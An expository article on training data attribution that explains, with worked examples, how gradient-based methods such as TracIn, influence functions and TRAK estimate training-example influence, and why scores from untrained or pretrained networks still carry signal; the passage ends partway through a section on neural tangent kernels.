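# Why gradients of an untrained network can still point to influential training examples

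## What influence is and how gradients estimate it

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, a program feeds it examples, such as labeled photographs, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong each prediction is), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After thousands of these adjustments, every example has affected the parameters, but the parameters don't show what effect each one had. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affects a model's behavior on a given input. Engineers use these estimates to find mislabeled data and to decide what to train on. Others want to use them to trace a language model's statements to their sources, or to pay the people whose work was used to train a model.

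The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the network without it, but this usually takes too much compute. Less demanding methods compare gradients, vectors that show how the loss on one example responds to a small change in each parameter. Much of the theory behind these methods assumes a network that has finished training. But in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed scores from networks that had never trained on the data in question, including some still at their random starting values, and several methods ranked examples better than chance. How surprising this is depends on what the scores estimate and which parts of the theory need a trained network.

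### Removing an example and training again

Fix a training example p and a test example q. The influence of p on q is the change in the model's output or loss on q when someone removes p from the training set, or gives it a different weight, and trains again. Leave-one-out influence is the plainest version. Write $\theta$ for the parameters after training on all n examples, $\theta_{-p}$ for the parameters after training on all of them except p, and $L(q;\theta)$ for the loss on q. Then

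$$\text{influence}(p,q) = L(q;\theta_{-p}) - L(q;\theta).$$

A positive value means the loss on q is higher without p, so p was helpful. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. A correctly labeled photograph of a tabby is probably a proponent for other tabbies, but the same photograph labeled "dog" is probably an opponent.

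Scoring a whole training set this way takes n + 1 training runs, one on everything and one for each missing example. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled photographs, has 50,000 training images. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) cut the time to train a small image network on half of CIFAR-10 to 17 seconds on a single data-center graphics processor. Even at that speed, 50,001 runs would take about ten days on one processor, and runs on the nearly full dataset take longer. Few organizations can afford to train a large language model even once, so scoring its training set this way is infeasible.

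Training is also noisy. It starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, and their outputs on q may differ by more than p's influence. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but estimating one example's influence to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs.

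Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, judged direct estimation computationally prohibitive, so they trained each model on a random subset of the data instead. Every run then provides some information about every example. The influence of p on q is the average difference on q between the models trained with p and the models trained without it. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from which training images were present, and they used the coefficients as influence scores. The predictions correlated with the true average outputs at above 0.99, but at 17 seconds each, the 300,000 runs would take one processor 59 days, even with a small network and small images.

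Leave-one-out influence also has a conceptual problem. If the training set contains two copies of the same photograph, removing one changes almost nothing, so both get a score near zero even when the pair matters a great deal. Garima and colleagues criticize the definition for this. Using random halves of the training set reduces the problem, because about a quarter of the halves contain neither copy.

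### What one gradient step does

The gradient methods begin with a much smaller event than retraining, a single training step on p. The per-example gradient $\nabla L(p;\theta)$ is the list of derivatives of the loss on p with respect to all the network's parameters, so a network with a million parameters has a gradient of a million numbers for every example. It points in the direction in which the loss on p rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore moves the other way, by an amount that the step size η controls:

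$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(p;\theta).$$

This step was meant for p, but q shares the same parameters, so the loss on q moves too. For a small move, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss on q as the old loss plus the slope times the move:

$$L(q;\theta') = L(q;\theta) + \nabla L(q;\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) + \text{an error of order }\eta^2.$$

Substituting the step into this expansion yields the first-order rule:

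$$L(q;\theta') - L(q;\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(p;\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a step on p lowers the loss on q. If they are perpendicular, the step doesn't change the loss on q, and if they point in opposite directions, the step raises it.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Let the loss be half the squared error, where the error is the prediction minus the target. The gradient is then the error times the input. The parameters start at $w = (0,0)$, so every prediction is 0. If q has input (1, 1) and target 2, its loss is 2 and its gradient is −2 × (1, 1) = (−2, −2). The table shows how one step of size 0.1 on each of three training examples affects q.

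| Training example | Input | Target | Gradient | Dot product with q's gradient | Predicted change in loss on q | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (2, 1) | 1 | (−2, −1) | 6 | −0.6 | −0.555 |
| r | (1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s | (2, 1) | −1 | (2, 1) | −6 | +0.6 | +0.645 |

For p, the dot product is (−2)(−2) + (−1)(−2) = 6, so the predicted change in loss is −0.1 × 6 = −0.6. The step moves the parameters to (0.2, 0.1), which raises the prediction on q from 0 to 0.3 and lowers the loss from 2 to 1.445, a change of −0.555. With a step ten times smaller, the predicted change is −0.06 and the true change is −0.05955. The error is a hundred times smaller, as expected for an error of order η². Example s has the same input as p but the opposite target, and its score is the same with the sign reversed.

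The approximation also works for real networks at ordinary step sizes. Garima and colleagues trained a network of 240,000 parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual training steps and found a correlation of 0.978.

### From one step to a whole training run

Influence concerns the outcome of training, so a method built on gradients has to get from one step to thousands. The most literal way is to add the steps up, and that is TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues proposed. Suppose that training uses one example at a time. Each time it uses p, the loss on q changes a little, and the idealized score of p is the sum of those reductions. Since every step belongs to some example, the idealized scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on q between the start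 of training and the end. Replacing each reduction by the first-order rule gives

$$\text{TracIn}(p,q) = \sum_{t\,:\,p\text{ used at step }t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(p;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q;\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step t. When training uses batches of b examples, each member of the batch gets a 1/b share.

Replaying every step is impractical. The usable version relies on checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that training programs commonly save along the way, and computes

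$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(p;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q;\theta_i)$$

over k of them, as if training used p once between each checkpoint and the next. On their digit network Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the step-by-step sum better than the final checkpoint did. Late in training the loss is nearly flat and the gradients are small, so the final parameters are not automatically the best place to look. They also allow a looser reading of the formula, as the effect p would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. On that reading p need not have been in the training set at all.

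TracIn does not require the model to have converged or the loss surface to have a particular shape. But it describes only the path that one run took, and it leaves out how a step on training example p alters all the later steps on other examples. Retraining without p would include those effects.

Influence functions aim at retraining directly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into machine learning from robust statistics. The derivation gives p a small extra weight ε in the training objective and follows the minimum as it moves. If training has converged to a minimum, the average gradient there is zero, and with the extra weight the condition becomes

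$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\nabla L(z;\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(p;\theta_\varepsilon) = 0,$$

with the sum running over all the training examples. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(p;\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(p;\theta).$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing p amounts to setting ε = −1/n. By the chain rule, the predicted change in the loss on q is then

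$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q;\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(p;\theta).$$

The formula is again a dot product of two gradients, but the inverse Hessian reweights the directions. A direction counts for less where the training loss curves steeply, because moving along it quickly raises the loss on the other examples. Suppose the gradients (−2, −1) and (−2, −2) came from a converged model whose loss had curvature 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The plain dot product is 4 + 2 = 6, and the reweighted one is 4/4 + 2/1 = 3. The correction can also change the sign. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, because pixel values are never negative. With it, the formula correctly identified harmful images that shared the label.

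The derivation assumes that the parameters minimize the training loss and that the loss is strictly convex, with a single bowl-shaped minimum, so that H has an inverse. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression for all ten digits, and its predictions for the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence closely matched actual retraining. Deep networks satisfy neither assumption in general. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the resulting mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts and found that three dominate. First, the formula describes a network that resumes training from its current parameters, while leave-one-out retraining starts afresh. Second, practitioners add a constant λ to the diagonal of H to make it invertible (they call this damping), which has the effect of holding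 the parameters near their present values. Third, most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so some of the change from retraining is only the effect of training for longer.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a good answer to a different problem, which is how the network would change if it had to forget p while keeping its other predictions roughly the same. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions, without assuming convexity, as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which differentiates the final parameters through every step of training. Both results support using the formula for neural networks, but neither gives a reason to expect it to work before training has begun. However, when the damping term λ is much larger than the curvature, the damped inverse is close to 1/λ times the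 identity matrix, so the formula ranks training examples nearly as the first-order rule does with plain dot products.

TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, avoids the awkward Hessian of a deep network by replacing the network with a linear model, for which good leave-one-out formulas have existed for decades. It works with an output of the network in place of the loss. For a classifier that gives probability $\pi$ to the correct label of an example z, the output is

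$$f(z;\theta) = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first step of the method is linearization, which replaces the network by its first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around a fixed point, the trained parameters $\theta^*$:

$$\hat f(z;\theta) = f(z;\theta^*) + \nabla f(z;\theta^*)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*).$$

As a function of $\theta$ this is a straight line, so fitting $\theta$ becomes a logistic regression in which the gradient $\nabla f(z;\theta^*)$ plays the part of the input. Such an input has as many entries as the network has parameters, possibly billions. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix R, which compresses it to a vector of manageable length k while approximately preserving dot products:

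$$\phi(z) = R^{\top}\nabla f(z;\theta^*).$$

With $\Phi$ for the matrix whose rows are the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and $\pi_p$ for the probability that the network gives to the correct label of p, the score from a single network is

$$\tau(p,q) = \phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(p)\,(1-\pi_p).$$

The factor $1-\pi_p$ is, up to sign, the residual, which is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct label. An example that the network already predicts with confidence has a small residual and gets a small score. The inverse matrix in the middle discounts directions that many training examples share, as the inverse Hessian does in an influence function. To reduce the noise from random starts, TRAK trains several networks on random subsets of the data. It averages the residual factors over the networks, averages the rest of the formula separately,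 and multiplies the two averages. Finally, it sets scores close to zero to exactly zero and moves the others toward zero by a fixed amount, because each prediction tends to depend on only a few training examples.

Park and colleagues found TRAK about as accurate as the regression on retrained networks, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents TRAK as the efficient alternative to mass retraining. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyzed its approximations one by one. Linearization and random projection can both introduce errors large enough to scramble the exact ranking of examples by influence, but examples with much larger influence than others keep much larger scores. Their main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples,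 which excludes many modern networks. Still, the result suggests that gradient scores in general sort examples only roughly by influence.

Every one of these methods needs dot products between gradients, and for the gradients of the output there is a standard name. The tangent kernel is the dot product of a network's output gradients on two inputs:

$$K_\theta(p,q) = \nabla f(p;\theta)\cdot\nabla f(q;\theta).$$

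For a network with a single output, the dot product of two loss gradients is the tangent kernel times the two prediction errors. In the two-parameter model, the gradient of the output is the input, so the kernel of p and q is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The prediction errors are −1 and −2, and 3 × (−1) × (−2) gives the 6 in the table. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers the kernel becomes a fixed function that governs training from start to finish. This limit is called the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. In a finite network, the kernel depends on the random initialization and changes during training, and researchers call it the empirical tangent kernel.

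### How to tell whether the scores are any good

Comparing scores with leave-one-out retraining takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. Park and colleagues proposed a less demanding test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, we draw random subsets of equal size from the training set and retrain a network on each. We then predict each network's output on q by summing the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. It is 1 if the scores put the subsets in the right order, −1 if they reverse it, and around 0 if they do no better than chance.

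Suppose a method gives four training examples a, b, c and d the scores 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 for their effect on q, and that retraining on three subsets of two examples each gives the outputs below.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual output on q | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| a, c | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| b, d | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

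The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so their squared differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula for m items is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (m(m² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Three subsets are far too few for a real test, since without ties the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set. They trained five networks on each subset and averaged their outputs, then averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples.

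The LDS depends only on how the subsets are ranked, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it either, because the subsets are all the same size. A method can therefore get the magnitude of influence badly wrong and still do well on the LDS. *MAGIC* (2025) also points out that the usual attribution methods, even when they succeed, predict how a newly trained network would behave on average, not how one existing network would have turned out on different data.

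LDS values well below 1 are normal. Zhang and colleagues applied TRAK to trained networks and obtained an LDS of 0.32 for a small image classifier that separates cats from dogs, and 0.17 for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Scores from an untrained network should be compared with figures like these rather than with a perfect correlation. TRAK also has some advantage in such comparisons, because Park and colleagues choose its final threshold to maximize the LDS.

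### Two places to start

"Before training" can mean two things. An untrained network's parameters are still at their random starting values, typically drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, so its only structure is its architecture, the pattern in which its layers connect and transform their inputs. A pretrained network was trained on general data but not yet on the data whose influence is in question. For example, GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so it is a pretrained network with respect to WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, until someone fine-tunes it (continues its training) on that collection.

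Zhang and colleagues tried gradients from both pretrained GPT-2 and a network with random parameters. If the pretrained model's gradients identify useful passages, this may be because of what the model has already learned about English. That explanation doesn't apply to a network with random parameters, so success there is more surprising.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scoring without training departs from the assumption of convergence, but suggest that it may work anyway because gradients at the starting parameters still show directions that reduce the loss. This is right for a single step, since the first-order rule needs only a smooth loss and a small step, and holds at random parameters as well as trained ones. But influence depends on the network at the end of training, and each step changes the parameters and therefore the gradients for every later step. The CIFAR-10 network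 on which Garima and colleagues tested TracIn took 13,500 steps (270 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 1,000). The first-order rule does not explain why a dot product that describes the first of these steps should predict anything about the network after the last.

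## Experiments that score training examples without training the network

DAVINZ, a 2022 method described in *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026), values a whole dataset before training, using the prediction errors and NTK of a network at its random starting values. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) does the same for single examples. When a network then trained on the data, its NTK changed fastest on the high-scoring examples. Both methods give one number to a dataset or an example, but influence concerns a pair, the effect of p on q. The main evidence for pairs comes from Zhang and colleagues.

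### Gradients at random starting values

Zhang and colleagues computed attribution scores from untrained networks and compared the scores with the behavior of normally trained networks of the same design. They used a logistic regression and a three-layer network on MNIST, and ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10.

The four methods were influence functions, TracIn with a single checkpoint, TRAK, and representer point selection. Representer point selection writes a trained network's output as a weighted sum over the training examples. Each term multiplies the similarity between a training example and the test input, measured in the last hidden layer, by a derivative of the loss. The formula is valid only when training has reached a stationary point of a regularized loss, so a random network doesn't meet its assumptions.

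| Test | Data | What it measures | Chance level | Result with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | 5,000 training and 500 test examples | Whether scores predict the outputs of networks retrained on random halves | 0 | TRAK best, influence functions and TracIn above 0, representer points near 0 |
| Mislabeled examples | 1,000 training examples, 10% with flipped labels | Whether flipped examples score higher than clean ones | 0.5 | TRAK best, influence functions and TracIn above 0.5, representer points near 0.5 |
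| Removal | 500 training and 100 test examples, three-layer network only | Whether retraining without the top-scored examples overturns a correct prediction | Removal at random | All four methods better than chance |

The second test scores each training example by its influence on itself, called self-influence. Mislabeled examples should score high, because a network can usually learn a wrong label only from the example that has it. The result is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen example with a flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The removal test used MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

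TRAK's scores improved as Zhang and colleagues averaged over more random networks, up to 100 in the MNIST experiments. They suggest that starting gradients work because they show directions that reduce the loss. The 50 retrained networks behind each LDS came ready-made from a public software library, and 100 new random networks can't all share their starting values. If the scores depended on one particular network's first step, gradients from unrelated networks shouldn't help. The useful signal must therefore be common to many random networks, so it must come from the architecture and the data.

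With only 50 retrained networks, the LDS is noisy. For a single test example, a method with no information would get an LDS that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14 (one divided by the square root of 49). Averaging over 500 test examples reduces that noise, but by less than 500 independent tests would, because the same 50 networks are used for every test example. Noise is unlikely to explain an LDS near 0.32, the figure for TRAK on trained cat-and-dog networks, but it could more easily explain an LDS of a few hundredths. Zhang and colleagues give the results for random networks as a bar chart with no table of values, so it is easier to establish that the effect exists than how large it is.

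Some of the three models are also more informative tests than others. In a logistic regression, the gradient of each class's output is the input, whatever the parameters are. Training changes the residuals but cannot change the features, so an untrained logistic regression is a much easier case for attribution. ResNet-9 is the hardest of the three cases, but it is still a small network with only two classes to separate.

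A harder test would compare the scores with a measure that needs no network, such as the pixel similarity of images with the same label. Zhang and colleagues don't make this comparison. They compare untrained networks with chance and, in the removal test, also with trained networks. Their experiments therefore show that an untrained network's gradients contain information about influence, but not whether any of that information comes from the network itself.

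### Direction and length

The dot product of two gradients depends on both their directions and their lengths. An earlier claim about untrained networks, which concerned only gradient length, turned out to be wrong.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to know which training examples a network could do without. They proposed the GraNd score (short for gradient norm), which is the length of an example's loss gradient, averaged over several networks with different random starting values. If p is the example and t the point in training, then

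$$\text{GraNd}_t(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_t}\,\lVert\nabla L(p;\theta_t)\rVert.$$

The reason for using length is a bound. Removing p from a training step changes the loss on q by an amount proportional to the dot product of their gradients, and a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths:

$$|\nabla L(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(p;\theta)| \le \lVert\nabla L(q;\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(p;\theta)\rVert.$$

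An example with a short gradient therefore can't affect any other example much in that step. But an example with a long gradient may also have little effect, since long gradients may cancel, as Paul and colleagues point out. Gradient length also doesn't show the direction of an effect. In the two-parameter model above, p and s have equally long gradients but opposite effects on q.

The 2021 version of the paper reported that training on a subset selected by GraNd scores from untrained networks could give much higher test accuracy than training on a random subset, and in some cases accuracy close to that of training on the full dataset. Paul and colleagues called this remarkable and concluded that a random network's representation of the data contains "a surprising amount of information about the structure of the classification problem", but reviewers were skeptical.

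So was Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, who suspected that the score at initialization mostly measured the size of the input. The linear case shows why. Let a model turn the input x into class probabilities $\pi_j$ through a single layer of weights. For an example with label y, the gradient for the weights of class j is the residual for that class times x, so

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2\sum_{j}(\pi_j - 1\{j=y\})^2,$$

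where $1\{j=y\}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An untrained model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1. The sum is then 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, whichever label is correct. Every example has the same factor, and the only thing that distinguishes one gradient's length from another's is the length of x. For a photograph, that is roughly a matter of how far its pixel values lie from the average.

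Kirsch found a strong rank correlation between GraNd at initialization and input length in three different implementations on CIFAR-10. Kirsch also repeated the pruning experiment, once with an updated copy of the original code and once with a fast version of ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet-9, that trains in about 30 seconds. Pruning by GraNd at initialization did no better than pruning at random, and with the fast network it did worse. Pruning by GraNd scores from a little later in training (epoch 20 of 200 in the original code) worked about as well as the 2021 paper had reported for scores from untrained networks.

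A software bug caused that coincidence. The 2021 experiments loaded saved parameters with Flax, a neural network library. When a program requested the parameters at step 0, Flax treated the zero as if no step had been given and loaded the latest checkpoint instead. The "untrained" networks were therefore already partly trained. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and hadn't rerun their experiments. They have since withdrawn the claim, and they state in the corrected paper that scores at initialization do not perform well.

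Their results for the early epochs still hold. They scored examples a few epochs into training by the length of the residual alone, averaged over ten runs, and could discard half of CIFAR-10 with a slight gain in accuracy. This fits the formula, because residuals all have about the same length at the start and become informative only once the network has learned the easy examples but not the hard ones.

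The failure of GraNd does not refute the LDS results of Zhang and colleagues, which rest on dot products between training and test gradients, but it casts doubt on part of their test with flipped labels. For TracIn with one checkpoint, an example's self-influence is its squared gradient length times the step size. By the calculation above, flipping a label in an untrained logistic regression leaves that length about the same. The same is true of deeper networks on average, because random initialization treats all classes alike. A particular random network may favor some classes, which makes gradient lengths vary with the label, but nothing biases it toward the correct ones. Influence functions do not help in the logistic regression either, because its Hessian depends on the inputs and predictions, not the labels.

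By this reasoning, TracIn's AUC at random parameters should be close to 0.5, but Zhang and colleagues report higher values. Chance could explain the difference. With 100 flipped examples and 900 clean ones, the AUC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a value of 0.53 would be very weak evidence of a real effect.

TRAK differs because its inverse matrix accounts for the direction of gradients. It gives high self-influence to an example whose gradient points in a direction few others share. In a mostly clean dataset, an image of a 3 labeled 7 is such an example, because most 3s are labeled 3 and most 7s are labeled 7. TRAK can therefore detect a mislabeled image without any training, so its lead over the other methods in this test is expected.

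### Gradients of a pretrained model

For the pretrained case, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and WikiText-2, which they divided into 4,656 training and 481 test passages. They computed TRAK scores from GPT-2 as OpenAI released it and again after fine-tuning it on the training passages, then checked both sets of scores against the outputs of models fine-tuned on random halves of the data. The LDS was 0.1821 before fine-tuning and 0.1613 after.

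Taken literally, this means that a model that had never trained on the passages gave better attribution scores than one that had. The difference is 0.0208, and Zhang and colleagues report no error for it. Elsewhere in the paper, TRAK scores from a fine-tuned GPT-2 get an LDS of 0.1689 against the same kind of target. That differs by 0.0076 from the fine-tuned model's LDS in this comparison, although the two figures nominally measure the same thing, and the gap is more than a third of the supposed advantage. It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning made little difference to the quality of the scores. That is still striking, since fine-tuning is the process the scores are supposed to describe.

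In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-2 on the 60% of training passages that scored highest for the evaluation set, and tracked its loss on that set. Scores from pretrained and fine-tuned gradients both led to a lower loss than a random choice of passages, and the two loss curves were close together. However, even two random subsets of this size would share about 60% of their passages. The test can therefore show that pretrained gradients are useful, but it isn't sensitive enough to show that they are as good as fine-tuned ones.

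More recent work has moved to larger models, usually to choose training data rather than to explain predictions. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) selected from a pool of 197,196 instructions with responses. They scored each example by how well its gradient aligned with the gradients of a few examples from a target task, such as math word problems or multilingual question answering. They computed these gradients on the pretrained model, using only its output layer. They compared this method with LESS, an established method that trains the model briefly and takes gradients from four checkpoints of that warm-up run. They fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 selected examples, for five tasks, with three random seeds each.

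Across the 60 combinations of model, task and size, the final task scores of the two methods differed by 1.3 points on average. Scores from pretrained gradients and random selection differed by 2.6 points on average, but that figure overstates the advantage of pretrained gradients. It counts gaps in either direction, and more than a quarter of the total comes from one combination, in which the models trained on random data scored 28.7 with a standard deviation of 12.1 while the others scored 73.6. Based on average scores, selection with pretrained gradients beat random selection in 38 of the 60 combinations, but in only 4 of the 15 that used Qwen3-4B.

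To test the scores more directly, Zhang, Wong and colleagues sorted the pool into ten bins by score, fine-tuned a separate model on the top 500 examples of each bin, and measured the loss on the target examples. With Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation between a bin's position and the resulting loss averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean that every step down in score raised the loss. The correlation was positive for 19 of the 20 pairs of model and task. Pretrained gradients thus rank large groups of examples well, at least in fine-tuning runs this short.

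Ranking single examples is harder. When pretrained gradients and LESS were each used to select 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, the two sets shared only about 360 examples on average, yet the resulting models performed similarly. Similar performance is therefore weak evidence that two methods agree on which examples are influential, and the same caution applies to the loss curves for GPT-2. Zhang, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods differ in more than the warm-up, since LESS also uses gradients from many layers and adjusts them for the optimizer.

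*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) isolates the effect of the warm-up more cleanly by testing a selection method based on the tangent kernel on Llama3-8B-Instruct, with and without a warm-up stage. Without the warm-up, the method still beat all the alternatives on average and came very close to the full version. *ZOIF* (2026), which estimates influence functions without computing gradients directly, also skips the warm-up to save compute. It calls the result a "local influence proxy" because the average gradient at a pretrained checkpoint isn't zero on the new data and the classical derivation doesn't apply.

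All of this later work starts from pretrained models. No other group appears to have published a repeat of the LDS tests on random networks, and one would be useful after the episode with GraNd. The evidence so far for the more surprising half of the finding comes from one paper and three small models.

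## First explanation: a wide network keeps the gradient features it starts with

If training changed a network's residuals but not its output gradients, that would explain why an untrained network can rank training examples. In some simple models, the output gradients stay exactly the same throughout training. In neural networks, they change less as the layers get wider, and in the limit of infinite width, the starting gradients and the labels alone determine the average influence of every training example.

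### A model whose gradients cannot change

In a logistic regression, training changes the residuals but not the output gradients. With two classes, the output that TRAK uses is w·x for one class and −w·x for the other, where x is the input and w the list of weights, so its gradient is x or −x. Without the random compression, the TRAK score of p for q is then

$$\tau(p,q) = s\;x_q^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_p\,(1-\pi_p),$$

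where X is the matrix of all the training inputs, and s is 1 if p and q have the same label and −1 if they don't. The weights affect only the last factor. If they all start at zero, the model gives every label a probability of 1/2, so the last factor is 1/2 for every example.

The untrained model therefore gets every part of the formula right except the differences between residuals. Suppose the rest of the formula comes to 0.4 for one training image and 0.2 for another. Both models rank the first image higher unless the second image's residual in the trained model is more than twice the first's.

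A deep network's output is not linear in its parameters, so its gradients change when the parameters do. The kernel explanation relies on a mathematical result that this change becomes negligible when the network is wide enough.

### Training a linearized network

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) studies how a linearized network trains. The paper linearizes the network around its random starting parameters $\theta_0$, while TRAK linearizes a network around its trained parameters.

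Take a network with one output and let the loss on each training example be half the squared error. If the steps are very small, gradient descent becomes a smooth movement of the parameters over time t:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

Each training example moves the parameters along its own output gradient, in proportion to its current error. By the chain rule, the output on q then changes at the rate

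$$\frac{df(q)}{dt} = \nabla f(q)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\sum_i K_\theta(q,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

This equation holds for any network. It is the first-order rule from a single training step, applied to all the examples at once and repeated continuously. It is hard to solve for an ordinary network because the tangent kernel $K_\theta$ changes as the parameters change. A linearized network has constant gradients, so its kernel stays at its starting value.

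Write K for the matrix of starting kernel values between all pairs of training examples, y for the list of labels, and $f_0$ for the list of starting outputs on the training examples. The outputs on the training examples at time t are then

$$f_t = y + e^{-\eta K t}\,(f_0 - y).$$

The matrix exponential makes different patterns of error shrink at different speeds. An error pattern that is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta\mu t}$ without changing shape, so the network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457, for a pattern that is nearly the same on every image, and a second eigenvalue of 0.00108. An error common to all the images therefore shrinks about 42 times as fast as the next pattern.

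For a new input q, let $k_q$ be the list of its kernel values with the training examples. When training has run for a long time, the output on q is

$$f_\infty(q) = k_q^{\top}K^{-1}y + \big(f_0(q) - k_q^{\top}K^{-1}f_0\big).$$

The first term depends on the kernel and the labels. The term in brackets comes from the random starting outputs and averages to zero over many random starts. Both can be computed before training.

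These formulas are exact for the linearized network, and Lee and colleagues tested how well they describe real ones. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Its outputs, loss and even individual weights closely followed the formulas. They also trained a wide residual network, a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers, on all of CIFAR-10 with a squared loss. With 1,024 channels per layer, it behaved much like its linearized version. But the match gets worse as the dataset grows, unless the network grows too. It can also get much worse late in training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because the outputs may keep growing instead of settling at a target.

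### Why the kernel stays fixed in a wide network

A network with one hidden layer shows why width matters. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, use one with m hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\max(0,\,w_r\cdot x).$$

Each unit's weights $w_r$ start at random values drawn from a bell curve. A unit is active on an input $x$ if $w_r\cdot x$ is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. The signs $a_r$ are randomly set to +1 or −1 and never change, so training adjusts only the hidden weights. All inputs have length 1.

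The derivative of the output with respect to $w_r$ is $a_r x/\sqrt m$ if unit r is active on x, and zero if it isn't. The dot product of the gradients on two inputs therefore only has contributions from units that are active on both:

$$K(x,x') = (x\cdot x')\times(\text{fraction of units active on both } x \text{ and } x').$$

The fraction is random, but with many units it comes close to a probability, by the law of large numbers. A unit is active on x if its weights point into the half of space on x's side. If the angle between x and x' is θ, the two halves overlap in an angle of π − θ out of a full turn of 2π. Since x·x' is cos θ, the kernel in the limit is

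$$K(x,x') = \frac{\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)}{2\pi}.$$

This formula no longer contains any random quantity. The kernel is 0.5 at 0°, 0 at 90°, and slightly negative between 90° and 180°.

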